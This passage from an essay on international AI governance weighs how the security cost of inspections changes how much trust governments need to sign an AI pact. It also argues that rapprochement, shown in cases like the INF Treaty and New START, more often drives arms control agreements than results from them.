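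Much of this disagreement is about how good the inspections are. In the example above, a government with no monitoring should sign if it thinks there is more than a 50 per cent chance that its rival will comply. Intrusive inspections that do 1 unit of harm lower the threshold to 33 per cent. If engineers could make inspections safer and reduce the harm to 0.2, the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, and trust would hardly matter. But if inspections exposed so many secrets that they did 2 units of harm, the threshold would rise to 67 per cent, and the government would need more trust than with no inspections.

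AI inspections still carry a relatively high security risk, because nobody has shown that a complete system can protect a state's secrets from a determined rival. The view that distrust is the main obstacle is therefore closer to the truth for a pact signed today, though better technology could make a pact possible without trust.

### Which cause the evidence favours

The evidence moderately favours the view that rapprochement and the signing of arms control agreements have a common cause, usually a political change or a shock that alters what at least one government wants or what its rival believes about it. Vaynman's statistics and the order of events before the INF Treaty both support this view. The evidence is only moderate because there are few detailed cases, and nobody can know what would have happened in 1987 without Gorbachev.

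Rapprochement more plausibly explains which agreements last. New START and Open Skies both decayed as relations between Russia and the United States worsened, and the worsening clearly began first in both cases. Rapprochement may also explain how ambitious agreements are, since the deepest cuts in nuclear weapons came as the Cold War was ending. The idea that agreements themselves produce rapprochement has the least support, since India and Pakistan were fighting within months of signing an agreement.

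Skeptics are right that technology alone rarely creates the will for a deal, but work on verification can't wait until relations improve, because relations can improve faster than the technology can be developed. The INF Treaty was signed less than three years after Gorbachev came to power, while *Verification for International AI Governance* estimated that the technology for checking data centres would take five years to develop.
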